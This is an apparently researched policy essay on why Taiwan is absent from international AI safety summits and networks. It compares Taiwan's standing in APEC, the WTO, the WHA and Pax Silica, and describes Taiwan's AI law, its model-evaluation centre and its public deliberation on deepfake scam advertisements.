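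One argument for giving Taiwan a seat is that fairness entitles its people to a say in decisions that affect them. In an opinion piece for the Portuguese newspaper Observador, Taiwan's foreign minister called its exclusion from the UN unjust and cited the UN's promise to leave no one behind. President Lai Ching-te said in May 2026 that Taiwan's people have every right to engage with and contribute to the international community.

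This argument does not depend on Taiwan's chip industry. It is strongest against the Global Dialogue, which claims to include every country. It is weaker against the AI summits, since about 165 UN members were not at Bletchley either, and weaker still against a network of ten safety institutes. It also assumes that Beijing does not already represent Taiwan, which Beijing disputes.

Audrey Tang has made the fullest case for including Taiwan because of its expertise. In a conversation published on archive.tw, Tang, speaking personally, said the test of any new international order is whether "demonstrated competence earns a seat". Tang argued that people confuse participation with recognition. Most international organisations depend on members sharing data, following standards and coordinating in emergencies, and Tang said Taiwan can do all of these without anyone settling its status. Tang proposed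 dividing participation into layers, such as data-sharing, standard-setting and joint exercises, so that Taiwan could join wherever it had something to contribute.

But experts can usually share what they know without a government seat, as the four who went to New Delhi could. The argument from expertise is strongest where the government itself has the knowledge, for example about how it enforces a law against fraudulent advertisements. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument from fairness, because giving out seats based on expertise would leave many poorer countries with a weaker claim than Taiwan's.

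Competence hasn't decided Taiwan's access in the past, either, as the loss of its observer place at the World Health Assembly shows.

The argument from chips is that governments can't make workable rules for AI hardware without Taiwan, which makes most of it. This appeals to other governments' self-interest, which may make it more persuasive than an appeal to fairness. But its supporters have to explain why Taiwan's government needs to attend, rather than TSMC alone. The argument could also weaken if more chip production leaves Taiwan. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026) that TSMC is investing US$265 billion in factories in Arizona and that Washington is pressing for more production to move there.

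### An editorial that asks what Taiwan can offer

*全球AI治理 台灣不能缺席* (2026), an editorial in the Taiwanese business newspaper Economic Daily News, appeared after the first Global Dialogue in July 2026. It complained that Taiwan has almost no say in AI governance, and that other countries may decide the rules for chips, models and data without it. But since Taiwan is not a UN member, the editorial considered it more useful to ask what Taiwan could contribute besides its supply chain than how much room the UN might give it.

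The newspaper proposed that Taiwan's government, universities and companies collect more text in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, and develop tests based on Taiwan's laws, history and society to show whether foreign models handle local terms and institutions correctly. The editorial described this as a matter of public safety as well as culture. The UN's Scientific Panel had just pointed out that people speak over 7,000 languages but AI models cover only a small share of them, and that translation errors could affect medical diagnosis and treatment.

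The government had already started on both. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported in April 2026 that a public collection of Taiwanese training text, online since December 2025, had over 3,000 datasets and 1.1 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). That is useful for adapting a model to Taiwan, but far less than the trillions of tokens developers use to train a large model from scratch.

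The newspaper's proposal is realistic because Taiwan can publish its tests and results without an invitation, and the UN's panel could cite them. But it does little to address the newspaper's own complaint, because better tests of Traditional Chinese would not give Taipei a say in rules for chips.

### The AI Basic Act

The legislature passed the law Hou mentioned, Taiwan's AI Basic Act, on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026. It has only 20 clauses, which mostly set out principles and divide up responsibilities. Mok and Chu (2026) explain in *Taiwan’s AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* that a committee under the cabinet leads on strategy, the National Science and Technology Council is the main authority, and the digital ministry has to write a framework for classifying AI risks in line with international standards. Other ministries then help the industries they oversee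 write safety guidelines and codes of practice.

The act is much less strict than the European Union's AI law. It sets no specific penalties for companies. Where existing laws conflict with the new rules on AI, the act gives priority to promoting new technology. It also exempts developers from compensating people harmed by high-risk applications still in research and development. Mok and Chu like this flexibility and think other Asian countries could copy it, but they criticise the act for leaving unclear how the government will protect digital rights or involve civil society.

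Taiwan could bring this experience to a discussion of how governments regulate everyday uses of AI. It has less to offer on the severe risks that dominated the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Mok and Chu describe no duty to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release, and a framework for sorting applications by risk does not replace such a duty.

### What the evaluation centre tests

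The AI Evaluation Center, which the digital ministry opened in 2023, is Taiwan's closest equivalent to a safety institute. Its first tests assessed language models in ten areas, including safety, fairness and privacy, according to Euroview's *MODA inaugurates AI evaluation centre*. The ministry developed the tests with the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a large Taiwanese laboratory, and planned to offer them free at first and charge later.

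By the end of 2025, the centre had tested 90 products and models that companies had submitted. It had also tested 77 open language models from major international developers on its own initiative, partly with questions from Taiwan's university entrance exam and partly with questions about Taiwanese values. Taiwan News reported the digital minister as saying that the centre had assessed 163 language models by August 2026. It assessed how well they understood Traditional Chinese and Taiwanese society, and whether they aligned with Taiwan's values.

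The centre publishes at least some of its results. Wang reports in *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5* that the Taiwanese company APMIC came first on the "Taiwan values" measure in an evaluation published in May 2026.

Unlike a safety institute's tests, these do not measure dangerous capabilities, so a model's result on Taiwan's entrance exam does not establish whether it is dangerous. Foreign governments would probably learn more from the centre's methods than from its scores, especially if they wanted to test models in their own languages.

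Taiwan's centre also has much less access to models than the British and American institutes, which have tested some frontier models before release under agreements with the developers. Taiwan's centre has mostly tested products that companies chose to submit and open models that anyone can download. As digital minister, Tang personally invited one developer to join the centre's pilot programme, according to a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. There is no sign that the centre has tested an unreleased frontier model.

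It is unclear how many people work at the centre. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs describes it in guidelines as a committee that develops policy and a group that reviews technical questions. This structure and the role of the outside laboratory suggest that the centre may rely on people employed elsewhere, so its staff count, even if known, might not be comparable with a safety institute's.

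The centre and LNE, France's national testing laboratory, are studying how well models understand dialects and proverbs, and plan to publish the results together. The centre also plans to try an AI certification scheme from UL Solutions, an American safety-testing company. The ministry says the centre is aligning its work with that of NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US safety institute, but this could mean anything from using NIST's published guidance to working with its staff.

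Taiwanese officials have also met the heads of safety institutes. Two weeks after the network's launch in San Francisco, Yi-Jing Lin, then deputy digital minister and now minister, spoke at a conference in Belgium and held talks there with Elizabeth Kelly and Oliver Ilott, who led the American and British institutes. The account by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Deputy Minister Yi-Jing Lin Attend the International Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024), mentions neither an application to join the network nor a plan for joint tests. Tang once described safety institutes as the counterparts of Taiwan's centre and expected them all to test models together. So far, Taiwan is not known to have taken part in the network's exercises.

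### Public deliberation on deepfake advertisements

Taiwan's most distinctive contribution may be its way of consulting the public. In 2024, when fraudsters were using deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images or video) in online advertisements, the government sent 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers asking how to respond. Thousands of people volunteered. Tang says the organisers chose 447 who together reflected the population by age, gender and other characteristics, and divided them into online groups of ten.

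The groups had to persuade each other, not just give opinions. One wanted a warning label on every advertisement that nobody had digitally signed. Another proposed making platforms share liability for money lost to unsigned advertisements. A third suggested slowing connections to platforms that ignored the rules, by one percentage point a day. AI systems helped combine the ideas into draft rules, which 85% of participants supported. The legislature passed a law within a few months.

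Tang claims that Taiwanese social media had no deepfake scam advertisements over the following year, but the government's own figures don't support a complete absence. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that its scans found 77,484 high-risk investment advertisements in the worst week, and a weekly average of 237 by February 2026. Advertisements impersonating real people fell from a peak of 38,139 a week to an average of 382. Comparing a peak with an average exaggerates the improvement, but the fall is still very large.

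It is harder to say how much the deliberation contributed to that fall. The law also gave the ministry power to punish platforms, and the ministry fined Meta four times in 2025, for a total of NT$18.5 million. Fines and constant scanning might have worked just as well if officials had written the rules alone. The deliberation may have mattered more for getting the law passed quickly and with little opposition.

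Not every consultation has produced rules. In 2025 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs asked the public about uses of AI and about risks such as loss of privacy and biased algorithms. The ministry says it received 5,994 responses, against a target of 500. It analysed them for use in later policy and turned some of the ideas into six studies of possible applications, including a personal financial planner and a health manager.

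Other governments could copy the 2024 method for questions about AI that ordinary people can judge, such as who should pay when a platform carries a fake advertisement. It would help less with technical questions, such as how to tell whether a model has a hidden dangerous ability. Taiwan doesn't need a seat to teach the method, and Tang has already told people from the safety institutes about the country's approach to deepfakes.

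### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group of governments that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it began in Washington on 12 December 2025, when the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and Britain signed a declaration. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), describes the declaration as non-binding.

Taiwan takes part but has not signed the declaration. The US State Department left Taiwan off the participant list it published the day before the first summit. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, later denied that Taiwan had been sidelined and said it had been "at the table" for discussions of manufacturing and semiconductors, Focus Taiwan reported. On 27 January 2026, Taiwan and the United States signed a joint statement endorsing the declaration's principles. The statement did not say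 whether Taiwan would sign the declaration, though the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* notes that American officials have hinted it might.

Hou, a serving deputy minister, represented Taiwan's government at the second summit, in Washington on 25 June. This was more representation than Taiwan is known to have had at any AI summit. Nine other participants, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, signed the declaration that week, but Taiwan did not. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) described it as a "non-signatory participant".

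The organisers announced a system to speed trusted cargo through customs and a training programme for engineers and entrepreneurs. They also expected governments to sign a declaration supporting "pro-growth" AI policies and investment in infrastructure. AI safety was not a main topic. James Huang, who chairs Taiwan's trade promotion body, talked about the group in similar terms in September. In *Pax Silica could boost Taiwan-Philippines tech ties, Taiwan trade chief says* (2026), he called it a very important alliance of democracies and discussed how Taiwanese companies could help build AI infrastructure in the Philippines.

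A further text, the San Francisco Declaration, came slightly closer to safety. The United States and nine partners signed it in November, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect infrastructure such as ports and computer networks. They proposed five working groups, one of them on the "security and resilience" of super intelligence, the term Washington now uses for AI, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). That group could in principle look at how to test models, but its remit isn't clear yet.

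Taiwan was not among the ten signatories. Neither were Germany, the Netherlands or the Philippines, which had all signed the original declaration, so Taiwan's absence from this text is not evidence of special treatment. Taiwan did not sign the original either, which is more significant given its central role in the supply chain, but neither government has fully explained why it did not sign.

### Training workshops and bilateral agreements

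Taiwan has a much more equal role in the Global Cooperation and Training Framework, which it founded with the United States in 2015 and helps run. The programme shares Taiwan's expertise with officials and specialists from other countries. Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) announced that it had held two AI workshops in Europe in May 2026, though it is unclear how much either dealt with the safety of advanced models. The framework would suit a course on evaluating models in Traditional Chinese or on public deliberation, but it offers training and does not set rules.

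Taiwan is a full party to its bilateral agreements, usually through its representative offices. It signed a digital trade agreement with Britain in June 2025 and another with Japan that December. Its digital ministry also planned a digital economy dialogue with the European Union for 2026. These arrangements deal mainly with trade and industry. Focus Taiwan reported that the agenda for a January meeting between Taiwanese and American officials covered AI supply chains, drone parts, digital infrastructure and critical minerals. It apparently did not include the testing of AI models.

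The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, lets Taiwan endorse international statements on AI when the members agree, an opportunity it lacks at the AI summits. Taiwan became an observer in February 2023, and the coalition later extended Taiwan's participation by two years. At a ministerial meeting in Estonia in October 2025, Taiwan joined other governments in backing a statement on AI and human rights. However, the statement concerns rights rather than the severe risks of frontier models, and China is not a member of the coalition.

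### The objection that these groups lack China

A supporter of a seat for Taiwan could object that these groups are a poor substitute. China is in none of them, and they mostly deal with supply, security or trade. If the main worry is an accident with a Chinese model, or a race between Washington and Beijing, a customs scheme for trusted cargo does nothing about it. The groups could also make cooperation with China harder. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that Mao Ning, when asked about the San Francisco Declaration, repeated China's objection to exclusive groupings in AI.

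A group can be useful for safety without China, as the safety institute network shows. The more serious weakness of these groups is that their governments have mostly chosen to discuss factories, minerals and investment, when they could decide at any time to evaluate models together without asking Beijing.

Supply-chain security partly overlaps with safety. Stopping chip smuggling limits who can train a frontier model, and protecting a developer's computers makes it harder to steal one. Taiwan is well placed to help stop smuggling. But a secure supply of chips also lets the members build more powerful AI faster, which is the point of a pro-growth declaration. A government could meet every aim of Pax Silica and still know very little about whether its companies' models are safe.

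Washington discusses some of the most sensitive safety questions directly with Beijing. Before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would work on ways to warn each other of AI safety problems and to share methods for testing advanced systems. Taiwan has no part in those talks. If an AI system caused an emergency that threatened Taiwanese chip factories, Taipei would have to rely on Washington to pass on what Beijing had said. Neither Pax Silica nor a trade agreement is designed to make up for Taiwan's absence from the talks.

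Economic Daily News did not accept a club of friendly countries as a full replacement for the UN either. Its editorial warned that governments cooperate less, and less openly, when they treat every question about AI as a matter of national security, and that the world could then split into rival blocs. It valued the UN for also including countries that are not like-minded. It advised contributing useful work wherever possible, without giving up on the UN.

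Partial participation may make a seat less likely. A foreign government that meets Taiwanese officials at Pax Silica, or "in the margins" of a summit, as the British minister put it, can say that it already engages with Taiwan and need not press a host to invite it. Tang hopes instead that a record of useful work will make exclusion harder to defend. Taiwan's experience in the Freedom Online Coalition is consistent with that hope, as the digital ministry credits Taiwan's active participation for the extension of its place there. But Taiwan only had to convince governments that were already sympathetic.

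## Is Taiwan's exclusion the price of Chinese participation?

The view that Taiwan's exclusion is the price of China's participation combines two claims. The first is that China would stay away or send a more junior delegation if an organiser gave Taiwan a seat. The second is that organisers leave Taiwan out for that reason. Either claim could be true without the other. A host might exclude Taiwan to secure China's attendance when China would have come anyway, or might never have thought about Taiwan even though China would have refused to sit with it.

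If the claim about Beijing is right, China should be absent or poorly represented wherever Taiwan has a seat. If the claim about organisers is right, Taiwan should do noticeably better in groups that China hasn't joined, because organisers there don't risk losing Chinese attendance.

### China and Taiwan in eight forums

| Forum | China's presence | Taiwan's presence | Name Taiwan uses | Is statehood required? |
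|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | A vice-minister attended | No seat | None | No; Britain chose the guests |
| Safety institute network | Not a founding member | Not a member | None | No; members are institutes or offices with a government mandate |
| Global Dialogue | May attend as a UN member | No seat, though Taiwanese organisations may ask to register | None for the government | In practice yes for governments, which register through UN missions; no for other groups |
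| World Health Assembly | Member | Observer from 2009 to 2016, absent since | "Chinese Taipei" as an observer | Not for observers |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Member | Guest at the 2013 assembly only | "Chinese Taipei" as a guest | Yes for members, no for guests |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) | Member since 2001 | Member since 2002 | "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", or "Chinese Taipei" for short | No |
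| APEC | Member since 1991 | Member since 1991 | "Chinese Taipei" | No; members are "economies" |
| Pax Silica | Not a participant | Takes part but has not signed the declaration | "Taiwan" | No; the European Union has signed |

China has shared a room with officials from Taipei in APEC for 35 years and in the WTO for more than 20, so the strongest version of the claim about Beijing, that it won't do this, is false. In both cases Taiwan accepted a name that does not suggest a separate state. The WTO's rules made Taiwan's membership easier, because any customs territory that runs its own external trade policy can join. In 1992, many members of the WTO's predecessor accepted Beijing's view that Taiwan should not join before China, and Taiwan became a WTO member a few weeks after China did.

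The word "price" doesn't fit the UN bodies very well. China belongs to the World Health Organization whether or not Taiwan observes its assembly, and it has never had to threaten to leave. In May 2026 it announced that it would block Taiwan's participation and then argued from the floor against the proposal to invite Taiwan, AsiaOne reported. If China had stayed away, it would have lost the chance to oppose the invitation. The same is true of the Global Dialogue, where the registration rules keep Taiwan's government out and China has no need to bargain with a host.

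The World Health Assembly is still informative because Taiwan's access changed while the rules for observers stayed the same. China attended eight assemblies with Taiwan as an observer and began blocking it only after the presidency changed in Taipei. Beijing's condition was therefore partly about which government Taiwan had, so no host or secretariat could have met it. ICAO's only invitation to Taiwan, in 2013, also came under the earlier president.

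All four AI summits have taken place since that change, and after Beijing cut off official contact with Taipei. Beijing also refuses to talk to the current president, Lai Ching-te, whom it calls a separatist. Nobody knows whether China would have accepted Taiwanese observers at an AI summit in, say, 2012, but the health and aviation cases suggest that it might have.

Groups and meetings without China are a better test of whether organisers exclude Taiwan to keep China involved. China was not a founding member of the safety institute network, and Taiwan still isn't a member. China also had no part in the testing session that Rishi Sunak chaired at Bletchley or in the leaders' declaration at Seoul, and Taiwan was missing from both. The organisers had no Chinese attendance to protect in these cases, so the wish to keep China cannot be the whole explanation. The same governments may still have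 left Taiwan out of the smaller sessions to avoid annoying China, which they wanted at the wider summit. That is plausible for Bletchley but less convincing for the network, which met on its own in San Francisco.

Pax Silica fits the prediction better, since China is absent and a serving Taiwanese deputy minister attended its second summit. But Taiwan remains a non-signatory participant, so China's absence does not by itself give Taiwan equal standing.

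A milder claim is that China would send someone less senior if Taiwan took part. At the AI summits, the rank of China's delegate has not consistently fallen when Taiwanese participants were more visible. China sent its most senior delegate to Paris, where Audrey Tang spoke at events around the summit, and less senior ones to Bletchley, where no Taiwanese participant is known, and to New Delhi. But China had many other reasons for choosing whom to send, and none of these summits tested its reaction to an official Taiwanese delegation.

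### APEC's terms for Taiwan

APEC is the nearest existing model for an AI summit with both governments present, because its members already discuss AI and none of them recognises Taipei. *China's harder stance toward Taiwan may impact 'equal participation'* (2025), a Reuters report in Korea JoongAng Daily, notes the lack of recognition and says that Taiwan does not send its president to the leaders' summits, "to avoid political problems". It normally sends a business executive or former official instead. Participation below the leaders' level is much less restricted. Serving ministers attend ministerial meetings, and Taiwan's foreign ministry says that people from more than 40 ministries and agencies take part in APEC's work each year.

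The two governments give different reasons why Taiwan may attend APEC. China's Taiwan Affairs Office said in November 2026 that it handles the matter under the one-China principle and APEC's memorandum of understanding and practices. President Lai's spokesperson, Karen Kuo, said that equal participation was standard practice in APEC and had "nothing to do with the so-called 'one-China principle'". Both statements appear in The Straits Times' *Taiwan appoints Acer founder as APEC envoy* (2026). The arrangement can work without either government accepting the other's reason, provided that Taiwan takes part as "Chinese Taipei" and its president does not attend.

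Beijing made acceptance of "one China" a condition of Taiwan's observer place at the World Health Assembly, and Taiwan lost the place when its president refused. Lai also rejects Beijing's claim to Taiwan, but Taiwan is a full member of APEC and does not need a new invitation to remain one. Its position at AI summits is closer to its position at the assembly, or worse, since each host draws up a new guest list.

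The arrangement has sometimes broken down. When China hosted the leaders' summit in 2001, the two sides disagreed about whom Taiwan could send, and Taiwan boycotted the meeting. Relations were much better when China next hosted, in 2014.

Beijing also tries to restrict what Taiwanese envoys do around the meetings. At the 2025 APEC summit in South Korea, Taiwan's envoy, the former economy minister Lin Hsin-i, met the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. China protested, according to Jurnalul's *China respinge îngrijorările Taiwanului privind siguranța găzduirii APEC în 2026* (2025). It had accepted Lin's presence at the summit but objected when a head of government treated him as a counterpart. A host that invited Taiwan to an AI summit on APEC's terms could expect similar complaints about private meetings, photographs and titles.

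### The digital and AI ministers' meeting, August 2025

Yennun Huang, then digital minister, led Taiwan's delegation to APEC's ministerial meeting on digital technology and AI, held in South Korea from 4 to 6 August 2025. *Minister Yennun Huang Led the Delegation to APEC Digital and AI Ministerial* (2025), from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports that representatives of the 21 APEC economies issued the group's first ministerial declaration on digital technology and AI. The declaration covered uses of AI, cybersecurity, digital infrastructure and access to technology, and called for joint work on a trustworthy and secure digital ecosystem.

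The ministry doesn't mention China in its account. But China is one of the 21 economies, so if the ministry's description is accurate, China and Taiwan both endorse an intergovernmental text on AI. No AI summit has produced one with Taiwan as an endorser.

Huang also told the other ministers that Taiwan's approach to AI governance rests on innovation, on safety and trust, and on fairness, and he argued for involving a wide range of people in decisions. The ministry, reporting on its own minister, says other participants praised this. The declaration's subjects were much broader than severe risks from frontier models, and nothing in the ministry's account suggests that the ministers discussed how to test for those risks.

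In May 2024 South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI summit in Seoul, which China attended and Taiwan did not. Fifteen months later, South Korea received Taiwan's digital minister at an APEC ministerial meeting on AI. South Korea had diplomatic relations with Beijing on both occasions, and Taiwan's status had not changed. But the two hosts could choose the summit's guests, whereas APEC's membership determined who came to the ministerial meeting, so South Korea could tell Beijing that it had no choice about inviting Taiwan.

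### Shenzhen, November 2026

China's turn as APEC host in 2026 was a harder test, because Taiwanese officials had to travel to the mainland and Beijing controlled the arrangements. Taiwan had asked for assurances well in advance. Its foreign ministry says that every APEC member, including China, agreed in 2024 and again in 2025 to a ministerial text under which all members should take part equally in all APEC activities, including those of the leaders' week. The ministry also says that a senior Chinese official wrote to all members in 2024 to guarantee that all attendees could enter, leave and take part safely.

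By November 2025 Taiwan and China disagreed about what China had promised. Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said China had given a written commitment while competing to host the summit and had since "added a lot of conditions". The Chinese foreign ministry told Reuters there would be no problem with anyone's participation. It said the key was for Taipei to respect the one-China principle and the memorandum, and that safety was not the issue.

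In practice, China let Taiwanese officials attend APEC meetings. The head of the Taiwanese foreign ministry's department for international organisations attended the first preparatory meeting in Shenzhen in December 2025. UDN's *我資深官員出席深圳APEC會議 外交部：彰顯完全會員身分* reports that he signed an agreement there to donate US$650,000 to APEC. Taiwan's labour and finance ministers attended APEC meetings in China in 2026 without incident. It is unclear whom Taiwan sent to the meeting on digital technology and AI that China had scheduled for the same year.

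The invitation to the leaders' summit caused another quarrel. Lin said that China had emailed it instead of sending an official to deliver it by hand. On 11 November, a week before the summit, Taipei named Stan Shih, the founder of the computer maker Acer, as its envoy and asked for a written guarantee of "equality, dignity and security". China's foreign ministry replied that representatives of the "Taiwan region" could attend as normal so long as the usual practices were followed, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'* (2026). It is not clear whether Taipei ever received the written guarantee.

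Taiwanese envoys have met Xi Jinping at earlier summits, but mostly just for a handshake or a wave, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's APEC envoy says he will speak with other members*. In Shenzhen, Xi and Shih shook hands twice, at the welcome dinner and before the next day's session. Shih said on his return that his delegation had taken part on equal terms with the others and that he had talked with Donald Trump, though he didn't say what about. ABC Color's *Taiwán asegura que participó "en pie de igualdad" en la cumbre APEC* (2026) reports that at the summit he also urged the members to share responsibility for steering AI beyond raw computing power and towards "true wisdom".

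Shih himself made the claim of equal treatment, and his government had an interest in the trip looking like a success. But there is no doubt that China's president hosted Shih, an envoy of a government Beijing refuses to talk to, at a summit where Shih spoke about AI.

APEC shows that China can sit with Taiwan on agreed terms, and that poor relations don't necessarily prevent it, but not that Beijing would agree to such terms today in a forum that has none, such as the AI summit in Geneva. China had wanted to host APEC, and it could hardly boycott its own summit. The terms for Taiwan were also 35 years old, and refusing them would have meant breaking an arrangement that China had accepted, in front of the other members. At an AI summit, a Taiwanese delegation would be new, and Beijing has reason to treat each new forum as a precedent for the next.

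### Tang's video at the Seoul democracy summit

The March 2024 Summit for Democracy in Seoul, the third in a series that Joe Biden started as US president, is an example of a host including Taiwan without a ready-made arrangement. Tang, then digital minister, said in a recorded video that Taiwan had suffered a disproportionate number of cyberattacks. Tang also argued for a democratic rather than technocratic approach to AI, for example one in which citizens help identify misinformation.

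South Korea played down this appearance at an intergovernmental meeting on AI. Neither government announced it beforehand. The programme handed out that day mentioned only a possible video message, in fine print at the end, and Tang's ministry left the appearance out of the minister's published schedule. The South Korean announcer then introduced Tang, a serving minister, as an expert appearing in a private capacity, the Taipei Times reported.

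These precautions did not prevent a protest. Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said Beijing firmly opposed South Korea's decision to invite Taiwan. He urged Seoul to respect the one-China principle and to stop giving a platform to supporters of Taiwanese independence. Beijing made no allowance for the label "private capacity", at least in public. This suggests that downgrading a Taiwanese official to an expert may not earn a host much goodwill.

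South Korea had no Chinese delegation to lose at the democracy summit, but China is its largest trading partner, and Yoon Suk-yeol, then president, was trying to avoid an economic backlash while moving closer to Washington. The AI summit in Seoul was also two months away, and the organisers may have wanted China there. The published record doesn't show how much weight they gave to each concern.

The United States had been nervous about Taiwan at the first democracy summit, in 2021, when Tang also took part. According to the Taipei Times, American officials cut the video feed after one of Tang's slides showed a map with Taiwan in a different colour from China. The timing suggests that the map was the reason but doesn't prove it. If it was, even Taiwan's most powerful supporter was uneasy about how Taiwan appeared at a meeting that China took no part in.

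### Other explanations

Non-recognition is the simplest alternative explanation, but it is incomplete. No government at Bletchley had diplomatic relations with Taipei, and a foreign ministry that deals with Taiwan only unofficially may routinely leave it off a list of governments. But no other APEC member recognises Taipei either, and their ministers still meet Taiwan's. Non-recognition complicates an invitation, because someone has to agree on a name and a rank, but doesn't rule it out. It would explain more if the organisers of an AI summit, with only months to prepare, had decided that negotiating a name wasn't worth the trouble.

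Hosts may also fear that China would attend a summit, sign the declaration and still punish them later through trade or diplomacy. This fear could explain Taiwan's exclusion even from meetings without China, which the need to secure Chinese participation cannot. Every national government in the safety institute network has an embassy in Beijing and would share some of the blame for admitting Taiwan. Evidence of actual punishment is limited. China protested to South Korea in 2024 and about the Japanese prime minister's meeting in 2025, but the reports of these protests do not describe any penalty that followed. China has sanctioned ministers from Paraguay and Belize, but those states recognise Taipei, which Beijing considers a much bigger offence than inviting an observer.

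Switzerland will host the next AI summit. Taiwan's foreign minister announced in May 2026 that he had arrived there for events around the World Health Assembly, AsiaOne reported. Taiwan could not take part in the assembly itself. Inviting Taiwan to the summit would be a much bigger step for the Swiss government than having the minister in the country.

Host officials who expect trouble may also leave Taiwan out without any Chinese threat, before anyone in Beijing or Taipei asks. South Korea's fine print looks like this kind of caution, since the organisers chose it before China had complained publicly. The American map episode may be another example. If no host ever offers Taiwan a seat at an AI summit, China never has to decide whether to stay away, and later hosts still won't know whether it would.

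Small guest lists partly explain Taiwan's absence from Bletchley and Seoul. Britain left most UN members off the Bletchley list, so most absences need no special explanation. Taiwan's role in making AI chips gives it a better claim than most of those states, but a British official drawing up the list may have been thinking about who develops or regulates AI models, and may have assumed that Nvidia and Arm covered the hardware. This explanation is weaker for the larger summits in Paris and New Delhi. They had room for Taiwan, and it is hard to argue that Taiwan mattered less to AI than every one of the hundred or so countries that attended.

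Taiwan may be outside the safety institute network partly because it lacks a closely matching institute. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center has mostly tested how well models handle Traditional Chinese and Taiwanese values. Members could reasonably have said that the centre does different work, although their stated priorities include common testing practices, to which it could contribute. Doing different work would be a good reason to reject an application, but there is no record that Taiwan applied. It also does not explain Taiwan's exclusion from the summits, which many governments without a safety institute attended.

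A general wish to avoid trouble with Beijing can explain more of these cases than a specific fear that China would not attend, since it fits the network and the democracy summits as well as Bletchley. But it is vaguer and so harder to disprove. There may also be a more mundane explanation, that Taipei seldom asked to take part and the organisers seldom considered inviting it. Taiwan's campaigns focused on the UN, and AI became a prominent part of them only recently.

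### The US–China AI dialogue

China and the United States can now discuss AI safety directly, without a host having to decide whom to invite or what to call Taiwan. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November.

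China and the United States seem to differ on whether the dialogue has already met. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry said on 24 September, just before the leaders' announcement, that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States. Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, chaired it. That explains why Chinese sources refer to a "next" round. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* cites the US administration as describing talks in November as inaugural, which suggests that Washington did not count the September exchange as the new dialogue.

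The November round is less certain. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to hold it on 27 November and were preparing it through their trade consultations. On 24 November, Abiri's commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), discussed what the dialogue should cover next. No account of the session appears to have been published yet.

Trump and Xi also discussed AI in person in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself. No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so its exact terms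 are uncertain, as is whether Beijing would describe it the same way. The two presidents met at the time of a summit that included Taiwan's envoy. Beijing evidently saw no contradiction in receiving Shih there and discussing AI with Washington separately.

The dialogue's planned subjects overlap with those of the safety summits. Bessent has mentioned AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities beyond governments. He also expects the two countries to compare their methods for testing models. If they do, a summit host would have less reason to treat its meeting as the only way to reach China on these questions, and it would lose less if China stayed away over Taiwan.

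However, the same channel might make China more willing to skip summits. A government that can talk to Washington directly has less to gain from a meeting with dozens of others, so its threats to stay away are more believable. But the dialogue leaves out Britain, Japan and every other government that might want to hear from Chinese officials. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, considers an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. China presents the dialogue as an addition to other forums. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, welcomed it in September while repeating that the UN should have the central role. Hosts will probably still want China to attend.

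### Documents that would settle the claim

The most basic evidence would be any requests that Taiwan's foreign or digital ministry made to the British, South Korean, French or Indian organisers, and the replies. If Taipei published these, outsiders could tell whether a host had refused Taiwan or Taiwan had never asked. A finding that Taiwan never applied to a particular summit would rule out a refusal by the host, but it would not show that Taiwan was welcome, since diplomats often avoid making requests they expect to fail.

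The hosts' internal advice on the guest list would be needed to establish their motives. A British briefing from 2023 would directly support the claim if it recommended leaving Taiwan out because China might otherwise withdraw, but would count against it if it mentioned only recognition or only the number of places. Britain's public position, which the minister gave to Alton, is that attendance is a matter for each host, and this does not explain why Taiwan was left out. Freedom-of-information requests might produce such papers, although British departments can withhold material that could damage relations with another state.

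Records of what Chinese diplomats told the organisers would be better still. A note that made Taiwan's absence a condition of attending would establish what Beijing demanded, but perhaps not what it would have done if a host had refused, since it could have been bluffing. For the safety institute network, minutes of the members' discussions about who could join would be useful. They might show that members considered Taiwan and worried about China, found Taiwan's evaluation centre unsuitable, or never discussed the subject.

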